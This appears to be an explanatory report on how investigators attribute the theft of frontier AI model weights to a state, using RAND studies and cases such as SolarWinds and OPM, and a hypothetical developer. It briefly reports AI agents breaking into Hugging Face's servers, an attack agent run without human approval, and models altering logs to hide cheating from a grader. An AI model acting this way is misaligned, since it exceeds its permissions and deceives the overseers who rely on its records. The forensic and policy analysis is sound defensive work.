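# Attributing the theft of a frontier AI model's weights to a state

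## What attributing a weight theft means and who does it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. Weight theft means copying the weights out of the developer's control, and attributing a theft means establishing who is responsible for it. Frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their day, are the most likely to interest a foreign government. Investigators have attributed computer intrusions to states since the late 1990s, but they have had almost no weight thefts to investigate, so most claims about attributing one are based on analogy with the theft of other data.

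A state would want weights because running a model costs far less than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments). Newer models have long since overtaken both, but a thief would still exploit the gap between training and running costs. Besides hardware, the thief needs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network, and RAND judged that the weights themselves might reveal it. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". The holder can run the model or train it further without doing any research. However, the report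 adds that a weight file is one model, and that the training methods behind it may be worth more in the long run because they carry over to the next one.

The other attraction is privacy, which an intelligence service may value as highly as the model's capability. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can see misuse and ban accounts, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this oversight weakens once people run a model on their own hardware. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the same applies to a stolen copy.

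### Weight theft, unauthorised access and distillation

News reports use the language of theft for events in which nobody copied any weights, such as unauthorised access, which means using a model without permission. Its most common criminal form is called LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) relays findings by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, about criminals who break into corporate cloud accounts and run AI models at the victim's expense. One of them made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. The security firm Symantec caught a related tool by setting up a decoy AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) quotes Symantec's researchers as writing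 that "the stolen model" plans and drives the attack, although the attackers were using a copy that someone else was running.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It transfers capabilities, often imperfectly, and the new model has its own weights. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (July 2026) that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had claimed evidence that the Chinese company Moonshot improperly accessed American models to build its latest one, Kimi K3. China rejects claims that its developers have used distillation unfairly. Distillation and unauthorised access can overlap, since a company may open accounts under false pretences to collect the outputs, but neither gives the company the original weights.

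The three events leave evidence in different places. LLMjacking shows up in the victim's cloud bill and access key records. Distillation may show up in the volume and pattern of questions from a developer's customer accounts. Evidence of weight theft would be in the storage systems that hold the file and the network paths out of them. So proof that a Chinese firm distilled an American model is no evidence that anyone in China has the model's weights, and a government that treated it as proof of weight theft would be accusing someone of a different act.

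An intruder who breaks in for free computing time could also gain access to the weights, though. In several of the break-ins that Google and Mandiant studied, the intruders used their initial access to search code repositories and databases for more credentials, which at an AI developer could include a key to the weight store. An investigator who finds LLMjacking there still has to check whether the intruder also took the weights.

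### The levels of attribution

The question "Who did it?" can have several correct answers for one intrusion. Lin's Hoover Institution essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible, which may be a gang, an employer or a government. In a weight theft, the main dispute is likely to be whether a company or its government was responsible, so it helps to use four levels: machine, person, organisation and state.

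The level of attribution an investigator needs depends on what the victim means to do. A company trying to cut off an ongoing transfer needs an address within minutes, while a prosecutor needs a person and can wait for years. Clark and Landau (2010) wrote in *Untangling attribution* that attribution is "not one size fits all". In the version published in a Harvard law journal, Clark and Landau (2011) used this point to argue against calls for an internet that would tie every packet of data to a person. They thought such a redesign would be a mistake for a country whose most serious cyber problem was the theft of data by people in other jurisdictions.

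A hypothetical theft shows how the evidence changes from level to level. Suppose Corvane, an AI developer, discovers eleven days late that someone copied a two-terabyte weight file from its storage to a rented server in Rotterdam over four nights. Whoever did it used the login of an engineer named Ines.

At the level of machines, Corvane's logs show the address that received the weights. The hosting company in Rotterdam can tell the Dutch police that the server took its commands from a home router in São Paulo, whose owner doesn't know it was hijacked. Clark and Landau (2010), in *The problem isn't attribution*, call this a multi-stage attack, in which machine A takes over machine B, which takes over machine C. Each machine may be in a different jurisdiction, and investigators need lawful access to one before they can identify the next. The trail ends at the intruder's own computer or, often,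 at a machine whose records no longer exist.

None of this shows who was typing. Ines may have copied the file, or someone may have stolen her credentials, and the log entry would look the same. Lin compares this to knowing which car hit a pedestrian without knowing who was driving. To identify the person, investigators can check where Ines was on those nights, whether her phone approved the logins, and whether the typing rhythm in the session was hers. Lin points out that a typing rhythm, like a fingerprint, identifies a stranger only if somebody already has a sample to compare it with. Suppose this evidence clears Ines, and an informant on a private forum supplies a post from a week before the theft in which a man who signs himself "grebe" asked about Corvane's storage system.

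To attribute the theft to an organisation, investigators need to know who employs grebe. Photographs from his office, a company email address on an old domain registration, or colleagues who use the same servers could tie him to a contracting firm. In this example, the firm sells hacking services to its country's security ministry and to private clients. At the level of the state, the question is whether the ministry ordered the theft, knew of it, or learned of it only once it was public. Nothing on Corvane's computers can settle that, but an intercepted order, a payment record or a source inside the ministry could.

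Even with all the facts, it may be unclear who is responsible for a theft by a contractor with two kinds of client. Lin contrasts this with a missile fired from a warship in peacetime. Ships carry national markings, states answer for their armed forces, and a government that blames a rogue captain has to prove it. No comparable convention covers such contractors, so naming "the responsible party" becomes partly a political and legal judgement.

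Lin's real example of an investigation that worked at every level is Mandiant's 2013 report on a group it named APT1. Mandiant's analysts traced intrusion traffic to blocks of IP addresses belonging to Shanghai internet providers and found that most of the remote-control sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. They also built profiles of individual operators from registration data and web searches, though they could not be sure of the operators' real names. They then matched the group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army by its mission, resources and location. Mandiant asserted high confidence but conceded that a secret, well-funded organisation might instead have done the same work for years just outside the unit's gates.

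Autonomous AI agents make it harder to attribute a theft to a person. Symantec's decoy caught an agent whose operators had instructed it to scan, break in and steal for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. CBS News also mentions an incident this year in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If an agent carried out the theft from Corvane, typing rhythms and office hours would be of little help, because no person would have been typing. Investigators would have to trace the machine to whoever deployed the agent, and consider that the deployer may never have asked for a theft.

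Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the same work into three layers. Analysts ask how the intrusion worked on the tactical layer, what the attack's overall design was and what kind of attacker it suggests on the operational layer, and who is responsible, why they did it and what response would fit on the strategic layer. The layers inform one another in no fixed order. For example, a spy's report that a ministry wants a certain model may arrive before anyone at the developer has noticed an odd log entry. Uncertainty tends to grow at the higher layers, because forensic traces can show how code got onto a server but rarely show a motive. Corvane could be nearly sure about Rotterdam and much less sure about the firm. Any statement about the ministry would rest on inference, and intelligence services signal this by attaching a confidence level to the statement. Rid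 and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the result depends on skill, time, sources and how much the damage matters to the government.

### How weights differ from records

The best-known precedents, such as the SolarWinds intrusions and the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), were thefts of information from government and corporate networks. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) recounts how hackers repeatedly broke into OPM between 2014 and 2015 and took personal and biometric data on millions of federal employees.

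Like a theft of that sort, a weight theft leaves the original in place. Lin observes that investigations usually start when a computer misbehaves, and Rid and Buchanan note that a company that sees no damage may decide not to investigate a breach. After a weight theft, the model keeps answering customers as before, so someone has to be watching the storage to notice the theft. RAND expects weights to be easier to monitor than most secrets because they take up terabytes.

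After the theft, stolen weights tend to leave investigators less evidence than stolen personal records do. Using personal records often means approaching the people in them, defrauding them or selling the list, and somebody may notice any of these. A spy agency can also keep such a list without acting on it. A stolen model can run in a government data centre for a few hundred cleared staff, without sending the developer any queries or using an account the developer could suspend. If the thief never releases the model or sells access to it, investigators may have to work from the traces of the intrusion and whatever spies can learn.

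### Who holds the evidence

The developer holds the first evidence: storage logs, the list of people and programs with access to the weights, and door and personnel records. It also usually decides whether anyone else can see them. If it rents its computers, the cloud provider has traffic and account records that the developer cannot see. Investigators need to collect all of this evidence quickly. Lin notes that internet providers may only briefly keep records of which customer had which IP address, and that some providers share one address among many customers and so may be unable to identify the subscriber.

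Incident-response firms such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike can compare an intrusion with those they have investigated for other clients. If the same server appears in two clients' intrusions, the firm can link them, which neither client could do alone. These firms also tend to attribute attacks publicly before governments do, and in more technical detail. According to *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019), CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the hack of the Democratic National Committee several months before the US government officially did.

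Government agencies have powers that no company has. The FBI can go to court for subpoenas and search warrants, and can ask foreign police for help with servers abroad. Lin cites John Carlin, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, as observing that "online" investigations happen mostly offline, through interviews, service providers' records and physical examination of servers. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications, sometimes through access it gained before an attack. The United States was reportedly monitoring North Korean networks before the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, receives reports from other victims and issues warnings. Allied services may have the missing evidence because a relay server was in their territory or because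 they were already tracking the same group.

Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources that an investigation can draw on its aperture, and they count a wide aperture among the strongest reasons why states with highly capable intelligence agencies are better equipped for attribution than even very capable private firms. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American defence, energy and space agencies that came to light in 1998. The FBI's investigators were at first overwhelmed. Defence Department analysts then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they used to check for recently installed communications equipment. Those sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

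American agencies were still working together in September 2026, when the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint warning about distillation, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Shepard and Eastland add that the government has agreed to share information about distillation with AI companies. The government and the companies could presumably share evidence of a weight theft through the same channels. It is less clear who would combine that evidence into one assessment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center for this purpose in 2015, but targeted it for cuts in the reorganisation it announced in August 2025.

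### Five classes of attacker

Before investigators identify the thief, they can ask how much skill and money the theft took. RAND's 2024 report sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these classes unchanged in 2026.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
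| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public methods, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

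RAND's scale measures operations, so it is better at ruling out suspects than identifying the thief. Only a few governments could have carried out a theft that needed OC5 resources, but anyone, including a government, could have carried out one that needed few resources. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about the theft of training methods rated exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and social engineering as feasible for every class of attacker. A state service that finds a password in a public code repository has no need for a billion-dollar operation. RAND also puts insiders in OC3 whether they act out of a grudge or for a foreign government, so that level doesn't show whether a state was involved.

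### The public record in late 2026

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French edition of a Reuters story, that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and asked them to describe their defences. He argued that a single theft by China could erase the American lead in AI with one click. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and none appears to have published a reply to Khanna since.

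Alper notes that there are few known cases of anyone stealing weights. RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The sources it cites concern a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state, and no government or company appears to have confirmed by late November 2026 that a state stole frontier weights. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a careful thief would leave little trace.

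Congress has concentrated on distillation. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released on 20 November attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted" from American models. None of its five headline findings alleges that anyone took weights. The report has a classified annex.

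## How long earlier attributions took: SolarWinds, OPM and others

No theft of model weights has been attributed to a state, so any estimate of how long attribution would take has to come from thefts of other data. Each of those has up to four dates: when investigators privately came to believe that a certain state was responsible, when an official hinted at it in public, when the government formally named the state, and when prosecutors charged individuals. The private belief usually becomes known only when someone talks to a reporter, so the recorded date is the latest possible one, and investigators may have formed the belief earlier.

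The time to attribution is easiest to count from the day the public learned of the intrusion. By then the victim has often known for days or weeks, and the thief may have been inside the network for more than a year.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, and much of the federal government used it. Intruders broke into the company and hid a back door in Orion's updates, which customers then installed. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructs the operation. The intruders tried out test code before adding the back door in February 2020, and customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June. Once installed, the back door lay dormant for about two weeks before it contacted the intruders'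 servers. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received it and that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them, including several federal agencies.

Investigators repeatedly revised the start of the operation to an earlier date. FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, first dated the earliest changes to Orion's code to October 2019. In January 2021 SolarWinds reported that the intruders had got in on 4 September 2019 and inserted test code eight days later, according to CRN's *Attack Was One of the Most Complex and Sophisticated in History*. Later that year the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told a conference that the first signs dated from January 2019, according to the security news site Duo. SolarWinds' investigators could not rule out even earlier access because they had no data from before then, the company's lawyers Merrigan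 and Phillips (2021) told the Senate Intelligence Committee. The investigators also could not determine whether the intruders had got in through an unknown flaw in another company's product, by guessing passwords or with stolen credentials.

**Disclosure, 13 December 2020.** FireEye found the first evidence in November 2020. On 11 December, the FBI phoned SolarWinds and that evening faxed it a request to preserve records. FireEye published its evidence two days later. It had the back door, which it called Sunburst, and a list of the attackers' servers and methods, but it didn't connect them to any known group. It used the temporary label UNC2452 for the activity cluster, meaning a set of intrusions that share evidence but haven't yet been attributed to anyone.

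Unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* almost at once that the hackers were APT29, a group that the United States links to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly blamed Russia on 18 December. The next day President Trump suggested on Twitter that China might be responsible.

John Wetzel of the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2020) reviewed the public evidence for the Russian claim on 30 December and called it scant. He compared the intruders' methods with those of APT29 and of APT41, a Chinese group that had hidden a back door in the CCleaner program in 2017 and reached 2.27 million computers. He thought the resemblance to APT41 was enough to make the group a candidate but fell well short of attribution. The comparison was shaky, since security companies had described the same intrusion differently and the public catalogue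 he used had gaps for both groups. Only three of the ten IP addresses in FireEye's report had any history of malicious use. Wetzel also passed on the view of Jake Williams, a security trainer who had worked for the NSA, that technical evidence existed but that publishing it would show the intruders their mistakes. So for more than two weeks outsiders had no good grounds to dismiss the China theory, though officials with access to secret material may already have had them.

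**The joint statement, 5 January 2021 (day 23).** In their *Joint Statement* (2021), the FBI, CISA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) attributed most or all of the intrusions to a skilled group, "likely Russian in origin", that they believed was gathering intelligence. They named neither a Russian agency nor the Russian government, and the FBI was still analysing evidence "to determine further attribution". Even this contradicted the president, as an AFP story in The Moscow Times, *Russia 'Likely' Behind SolarWinds Hack* (2021), pointed out. Pompeo and members of Congress had already gone further, according to Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA, NSA & ODNI Cite Russia in Joint Statement*. Senator Mark Warner, then vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, blamed the administration for the delay. His *Statement of Sen. Warner on FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA Announcement*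 (2021) called it unfortunate that a tentative attribution had taken more than three weeks.

According to DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, media leaks were at first the only substantive public link between the attack and Russian intelligence. On 11 January 2021 (day 29), researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Sunburst resembled Kazuar, a back door in use since at least 2015. Both programs used the same formula to calculate how long to wait between contacts, and both waited for weeks, which is unusual. Both disguised text with the same hashing method (a way of turning text into a number) and added an extra step at the end. They also built an identification code for each victim in a similar way. None of these features was identical in the two programs.

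Kaspersky offered five explanations:

- The same group wrote both programs.
- Sunburst's authors borrowed ideas from Kazuar.
- Both groups got their malware from the same supplier.
- A Kazuar developer changed teams and took knowledge along.
- Sunburst's authors planted the resemblance to shift the blame, which would make it a false flag.

The dates counted somewhat against a false flag. Kaspersky's oldest Sunburst sample with the extra hashing step came from February 2020, while the earliest known Kazuar sample with it came from around November. A forger would have had to guess that Kazuar's developers would add the step, or to have seen a version that nobody else had noticed. Kaspersky declined to choose an explanation. Analysts associate Kazuar with Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russia's FSB, so the best public technical evidence supported attribution to Russia better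 than attribution to the SVR, the separate Russian service that the US government was about to name.

On 15 April 2021 (day 123), the Biden administration formally blamed the SVR, acting through APT29, and said the intelligence community had high confidence in the attribution. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials presented this as an update to the January assessment. The same day, the government expelled ten Russian officials and imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies that it accused of supporting Russian intelligence's cyber programmes. According to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*, Britain endorsed the SVR finding, while the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the service.

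American agencies also published an advisory that day on the SVR's methods. But the blogger r-dube (2021) noted in *US Government's attribution for the SolarWinds hack* that the White House fact sheet did not disclose the clues that tied APT29 to the intrusion. The claim had become much stronger since January, but the public still couldn't check the link to APT29. The government had reached high confidence about the culprit before SolarWinds' own investigators worked out how the intruders got in, which they still hadn't done by August.

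In April 2022, about 16 months after the SolarWinds compromise became public, Mandiant merged UNC2452, its label for the intruders, into APT29. It had tracked APT29 since at least 2014, yet in December 2021 *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) still referred only to "suspected Russian" actors. *UNC2452 attacks traced back to Russian espionage group* (Security Solutions Media, 2022) reports that Mandiant based the merger on data it had collected first-hand and a long comparison with what it knew of APT29. The merger was useful confirmation because Mandiant had its own evidence, but it was not fully independent, since the analysts had known the government's conclusion for a year.

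American prosecutors do not appear to have publicly charged anyone with the SolarWinds intrusion.

### The Office of Personnel Management

OPM keeps the US government's employment records. On 4 June 2015 it announced that intruders had taken the records of about four million current and former federal employees, and it later raised the total to more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. Officials told reporters on the day of the announcement that they suspected China. On 25 June, 21 days later, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper called China "the leading suspect" at a conference and added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

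Investigators had reasons to suspect China early on. They found a malware family called Sakula that had also turned up in intrusions against American companies, and security firms had already tied similar activity to Chinese groups. Someone had used the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego, to register a web address that imitated OPM's, and analysts had seen similar registrations in related intrusions. A foreign intelligence service also has obvious uses for a list of people with security clearances. A criminal gang would probably have tried to sell the records, and nobody found them for sale. None of this proved that a Chinese agency had ordered the theft, but Clapper could name China as a suspect without that proof.

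The Obama administration never formally blamed China for the OPM breach, for reasons of policy as well as evidence: American agencies steal other governments' personnel data when they can, and President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September 2015. That December, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Chinese investigators had found the breach to be a criminal case with no state involvement. The *Washington Post* reported that China had arrested several hackers. China published no names or evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether those arrested were the thieves.

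In August 2017, more than two years after the disclosure, the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese national, when he landed in Los Angeles. Prosecutors accused him of supplying the Sakula malware to people who broke into American companies. Reporters quickly connected the case with OPM because of the malware, but the criminal complaint did not mention OPM. Yu pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge and was sentenced to time served. His case linked him to the malware, but linking him or anyone he supplied to the theft of the personnel records would take more evidence.

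Officials became more direct over time. In September 2018 John Bolton, the national security adviser, whose own file was among those taken, said publicly that such files had found a new home in Beijing. In February 2020 Attorney General William Barr listed OPM among China's thefts while announcing charges over a different breach. Neither man presented evidence, and an aside at a press conference carries less weight than a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies. There is therefore no clear date on which the United States formally named China for the OPM breach. On a generous reading, the date is that of Bolton's remark, day 1,204.

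Officials named suspects within weeks, but the government took years to assign formal blame. An official who names a suspect can rely on secret sources and circumstantial evidence, and can leave room to be wrong. A formal accusation takes longer because it invites demands that the government prove its claim and respond to the breach. Prosecutors need still more evidence, because they must be ready to prove a charge against a particular person using only what they can show in court.

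### Sony, Microsoft Exchange and Equifax

The Sony Pictures attack was the fastest of the well-known cases to be attributed. On 24 November 2014 attackers disabled thousands of the film studio's computers, and over the following weeks they released its emails and films. News reports of a possible North Korean connection appeared within days, because Sony was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 9 December an FBI official said the bureau had not attributed the attack. On 19 December, 25 days after the attack, the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing similarities to malware and servers it had previously linked to North Korea. Some security researchers were unconvinced, and the FBI's director, James Comey, later added that the attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses.

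In early March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that intruders were using previously unknown flaws in its Exchange email software. It attributed the intrusions to a group it called Hafnium, which it said was state-sponsored and operated from China. GAO found that intruders had used the flaws as early as January. On 19 July, more than four months after Microsoft's disclosure, the White House said with a high degree of confidence that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security were responsible. The European Union, NATO and several allied governments issued statements the same day, though their wording differed. In July 2025, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of two Chinese men after Italian police had arrested one of them, Xu Zewei, in Milan.

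Equifax, a credit-reporting company, announced on 7 September 2017 that intruders had taken the personal data of some 143 million Americans. By the end of the month, Bloomberg had reported that investigators saw signs of a state operation. The government did not officially name a culprit until 10 February 2020, when the Justice Department announced an indictment of four members of the Chinese military. Part of the delay came from the government waiting until it could charge specific people.

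The table counts days from public disclosure.

| Case | Private belief visible by | First official hint | Formal naming | Criminal charges made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony (24 November 2014) | About day 4, press reports | Day 23, unnamed officials | Day 25 | Day 1,382, one North Korean programmer |
| OPM (4 June 2015) | Day 0, unnamed officials | Day 21, Clapper | Never by a formal statement; Bolton's remark on day 1,204 | None for the breach itself; arrest over related malware on day 809 |
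| Equifax (7 September 2017) | Day 22, press report | No clear date | Day 886 | Day 886, four Chinese officers |
| SolarWinds (13 December 2020) | Day 0, unnamed officials | Day 5, Pompeo | Day 23 ("likely Russian"); day 123 (SVR) | None known |
| Microsoft Exchange (2 March 2021) | Day 0, Microsoft | No clear date | Day 139 | Day 1,589, two Chinese nationals |

Within about three weeks, somebody close to the investigation in each of the five cases suspected the country that the government later blamed. Formally naming that country took from 25 days to several years. Forensic difficulty alone can't explain that range.

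### What sets the pace

Attribution is faster when investigators already know the group. The FBI could compare the Sony malware with samples it had previously linked to North Korea, and Microsoft named Hafnium on the day of disclosure. FireEye was not willing to match the SolarWinds evidence to a known group, so it tracked the intruders as a new one, and Mandiant took 16 months to identify them. A state stealing model weights might use a group that Mandiant has followed for a decade, or it might recruit an employee with no past thefts for analysts to compare.

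Logs matter because investigators often start late. GAO found that some federal agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and that others kept none. On the day of the SolarWinds disclosure, a 180-day log would have reached back to 16 June 2020, but the infected updates had stopped being available in early June. An agency with such a log would have seen some of what the back door did afterwards but missed its arrival. Of the 12 agencies that sent GAO their lessons from the two incidents, eight said that gaps in their network and log coverage had kept them from responding quickly. The SolarWinds intruders were inside the company for nearly two years before anyone noticed, so an AI developer would need to keep storage and network logs for considerably longer than six months to avoid the same problem.

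Missing logs did not prevent the attribution to the SVR, probably because the government had secret sources. An intelligence service that can read a ministry's messages may learn who was responsible without knowing how they got in. Secret sources help a government reach a private conclusion sooner, but they can delay the steps that follow, such as sharing evidence. An ODNI official told GAO that sharing information among intelligence agencies, law enforcement and companies was difficult and time-consuming because each piece could have a different classification level. The victim may learn the least. Merrigan and Phillips told the Senate that SolarWinds had given the FBI terabytes of records and received very little information in return. An AI developer could likewise find that the government is sure who took its weights but won't explain how it knows.

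Political will is hardest to measure because governments rarely admit to waiting. In the SolarWinds case, the United States changed presidents on day 38. The new administration named the SVR 85 days later, on the same day as its sanctions and expulsions and in the same week that President Biden spoke to President Putin. Some of that time may have gone into raising the agencies' confidence, and some into drafting the sanctions and consulting allies, but nobody outside the government can say how much went to each. The Exchange statement also came with a coalition of allies, which takes time to assemble. The date of a formal attribution therefore shows when a government was ready to act, which may be well after it was sure.

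The Exchange case is the best evidence that the time attribution takes depends more on political will and coordination than on discovery. Microsoft named a state-sponsored Chinese group on the first day. The government's interagency group for the incident first met two weeks later, on 16 March, and involved private companies more closely than earlier such groups had. The formal statement still took another four months. It went further than Microsoft by tying the hackers to a particular ministry, so investigators may have found new evidence during some of that time.

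### Why the timed cases are a biased sample

The average delay among attributed cases underestimates how long attribution takes, because it leaves out cases that are still open. Governments formally named a culprit for the Sony, SolarWinds, Exchange and Equifax breaches after 25, 123, 139 and 886 days, an average of 293 days. If six comparable thefts from the same period had never been attributed, that average would be the same, but most of the ten cases would still be open. Statisticians handle this problem by counting each open case as lasting at least as long as it has so far, but they need a list of open cases to do so, and some of those are secret or undiscovered.

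The famous cases are also unusual because they affected enough people, or embarrassed the government enough, to get months of attention from the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Investigators may also have solved them because they already knew the groups responsible, which would bias the sample towards the culprits who are easiest to identify.

Researchers could calculate attribution delays for hundreds of incidents from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a database that a group of European research institutes maintains. It records when an incident took place and, if somebody has attributed it, who did so and when. The results would describe only intrusions that became public, and researchers would need to distinguish accusations by security companies from formal government statements, which have different dates. No average from the database appears to have become a standard estimate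 of how long attribution takes.

Besides being biased, the sample includes no thefts of model weights. A developer that discovers such a theft might tell only the government, leaving no public disclosure from which to measure the time to attribution. If the government later announced the theft and the culprit together, the delay would look like zero, even if the investigation had taken two years.

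### The pace in a fictional weight theft

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In its chapter for February 2027, China steals the weights of the most advanced model of OpenBrain, an invented American company. An AI system that monitors the company's traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable, and before the month ends the president authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on China's leading AI developer.

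The speed of the attribution in this story is plausible. Officials suspected the right country within days in several of the real cases, and a president who retaliates in secret doesn't have to convince allies or a court. The story's timeline should therefore be compared with how long officials took to form a private belief, and a few days or weeks would be normal for that. Evidence that leaves no doubt is less plausible. On day 6 of the SolarWinds case, the secretary of state and the president were publicly blaming different countries, although both had access to the intelligence agencies.

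Assuming a quick discovery is also optimistic, judging by past cases. SolarWinds' intruders went unnoticed for almost two years, until another company detected them. The size of a weight file should make its theft easier to spot, as RAND expected, but only if the thief moves the file in one large transfer through a network the developer monitors. A patient thief could send it out in small pieces, and an employee could carry it out on a drive.

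## Confirming that weights were copied and listing the possible thieves

Investigators have to confirm that a model's weights were stolen before they ask who stole them. The first sign may be an odd login, an automatic alarm or a rumour, and any of these can have an innocent explanation. Finding the weights on someone else's computer would confirm the theft, but a careful thief will keep them hidden, so investigators would probably have to reconstruct the copying from the developer's own records.

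### The records to collect

Storage logs at Corvane, the invented developer whose two-terabyte weight file went to a rented server in Rotterdam, list every account that read the file, with the time and the amount read. Reading the file is routine, because every server that answers customers loads the weights when it starts. Investigators therefore compare the log with the list of machines that should have loaded them. They find that Ines's login was used to read the whole file on a machine that has never served a customer.

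Identity records show who or what approved that login and where the session came from. They help only if each person and program has its own credentials. In its August 2026 technical report on how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said that many of its research programs had shared one credential for Artifactory, a store of software packages. Nobody could tell from that credential alone which program had used it.

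Network records show how many bytes each machine sent, and to what address. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size. If the machine that read Corvane's weights sent two terabytes to an unfamiliar server in Rotterdam over the same four nights, that is close to proof of copying. A smaller total doesn't rule out theft, because a thief can shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. The thief may also have taken only part of the file, which may not run.

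These network records would not show someone carrying a drive out of the building, so investigators also need door records, camera footage, logs of plugged-in devices, and an inventory of drives that includes backups and any sent away for repair or destruction.

The developer can destroy evidence as soon as it starts removing the intruder, because the normal ways to do so include restarting machines, which wipes their memory, and reinstalling software, which destroys traces on their disks. Investigators should first copy the memory of running machines, then switch off automatic log deletion, and then copy the disks. They should keep the copies on a system the intruder cannot reach, compute a digital fingerprint of each one to show that nobody altered it, and record who handled it. They also need to ask the cloud provider and the Rotterdam hosting company to keep their records.

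Log tampering is a realistic worry. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

### How long the copying takes and how long the logs last

A two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to copy at one gigabit per second and 20 days at 100 gigabytes a day. The fast copy should produce an obvious spike in traffic but could finish before anyone reads the alert. The slow copy gives the developer more time to notice, but each day's transfer is easier to mistake for normal traffic.

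Whether investigators can see the copying afterwards depends on how long the developer keeps its logs. Suppose that Corvane keeps them for 90 days and that the intruder was in its network for 400 days before anyone noticed, compared with nearly two years in the SolarWinds case. The logs from the first 310 days are then gone. If the copying took 20 days and was equally likely to fall anywhere in the intrusion, there is a 76% chance that the remaining logs cover none of it, a 5% chance that they cover part of it and an 18% chance that they cover all of it.

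The real odds may be worse, since a thief who can reach the weights has little reason to wait. But a thief who stays may come back for the next model, and that second copy could fall within the logs. If investigators find nothing in 90 days of records, they can conclude only that they saw no copy leave in those 90 days, not that nobody took the weights. Corvane could improve its position cheaply by keeping daily totals of outgoing traffic for several years, even if it deletes the detailed logs.

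### Detecting weights that leave in a model's answers

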